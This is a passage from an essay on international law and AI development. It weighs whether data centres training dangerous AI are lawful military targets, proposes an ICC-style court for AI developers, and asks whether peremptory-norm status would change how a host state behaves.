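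Legal writing in 2026 on attacks against data centres has mostly concerned wars already under way. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, discuss reports from March that Iranian drones had hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, argue that the defending side's peacetime decisions about where to put data centres may determine the danger to civilians when war comes.

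Even if force were otherwise justified, it would matter whether the data centre being attacked was civilian or military. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that attackers must treat a data centre as civilian unless they can conclude that it contributes effectively to military action or that someone intends to use it that way. If it serves both soldiers and civilians, they must also weigh the harm to everyone who depends on it.

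If a company training superintelligence for commercial customers contributes nothing to military action, its data centre could be an unlawful target even if the system threatened all of humanity. The law of armed conflict defines lawful targets by their military role, not by how dangerous they are. The data centre might also store hospital records or run a bank's payments.

### An international court for AI developers

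Governments can be hard to sue and dangerous to attack, so it might be better to pursue the developers. Pearce's *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (February 2025) suggested that an AI treaty could learn from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide. The suggestion was about a treaty rather than a peremptory norm.

The ICC acts only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute properly. An AI court with the same rule could leave most cases to national regulators and step in if a government protected its own company. Pearce also recommends studying the ICC's detailed rules on cooperation, because a company, its engineers and its data centres may be in different countries. Without international oversight, a company could develop a forbidden system where the rules were lax and profit from it elsewhere.

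Pearce accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The ICC prosecutes people, while an AI treaty would mainly need to deal with companies. Many would consider genocide far worse than exceeding a limit on AI development, and Pearce thinks states are unlikely to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court. A financial penalty like those in the EU's AI Act seems more realistic.

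The refusing state would remain the main problem. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the ICC, and the Court has no police. Mongolia is a member, but in September 2024 it received President Putin and did not arrest him, despite the Court's warrant. Peremptory rank would not give an AI court jurisdiction, just as it does not give the ICJ any. The court might still be able to act against a company's assets and managers in member states. Executives who could no longer travel safely to Paris or Tokyo might be more reluctant than their government to continue the project.

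### Would the host state behave differently?

De Wet is sceptical that peremptory rank changes much. In the cases de Wet reviewed up to 2019, calling a norm peremptory generally did not affect the outcome. For example, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights invoked peremptory norms to require states to prosecute abuses, but human rights treaties already required this. De Wet thinks the main benefit is moral, because a peremptory norm makes opponents work harder to defend themselves and puts more pressure on lawmakers.

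De Wet partly blames the content of peremptory norms, which tends to be either very narrow or very vague. States can agree that torture is forbidden and still disagree about which prison conditions amount to torture. They would likewise disagree about which AI systems were catastrophically dangerous. De Wet also worries that raising some norms above others makes the rest look less important. If governments treated the AI ban as the rule that mattered most, they might neglect ordinary duties to test systems and report accidents.

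But court cases probably understate the effect. A government that abandons a project on its lawyers' advice never appears in a judgment, and neither does a supplier that turns down an order. Investors, insurers and engineers might also avoid work that almost every country considered a grave breach of international law. These effects are hard to measure and hard to separate from those of an ordinary ban.

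The host state's dependence on other countries would probably matter more than its legal arguments. If it had to import chips, its suppliers' legal obligations could stop the project. If it made its own chips, had a large home market and could veto Security Council resolutions, it could hold out much longer.

In 1971 the ICJ held that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal and that other states must not recognize or support it. The Court observed that calling a situation illegal "does not by itself put an end to it", and Namibia did not become independent until 1990, 19 years later. A company might finish training a banned AI system in a few months, so other governments would need to cut off its supplies before the training began.
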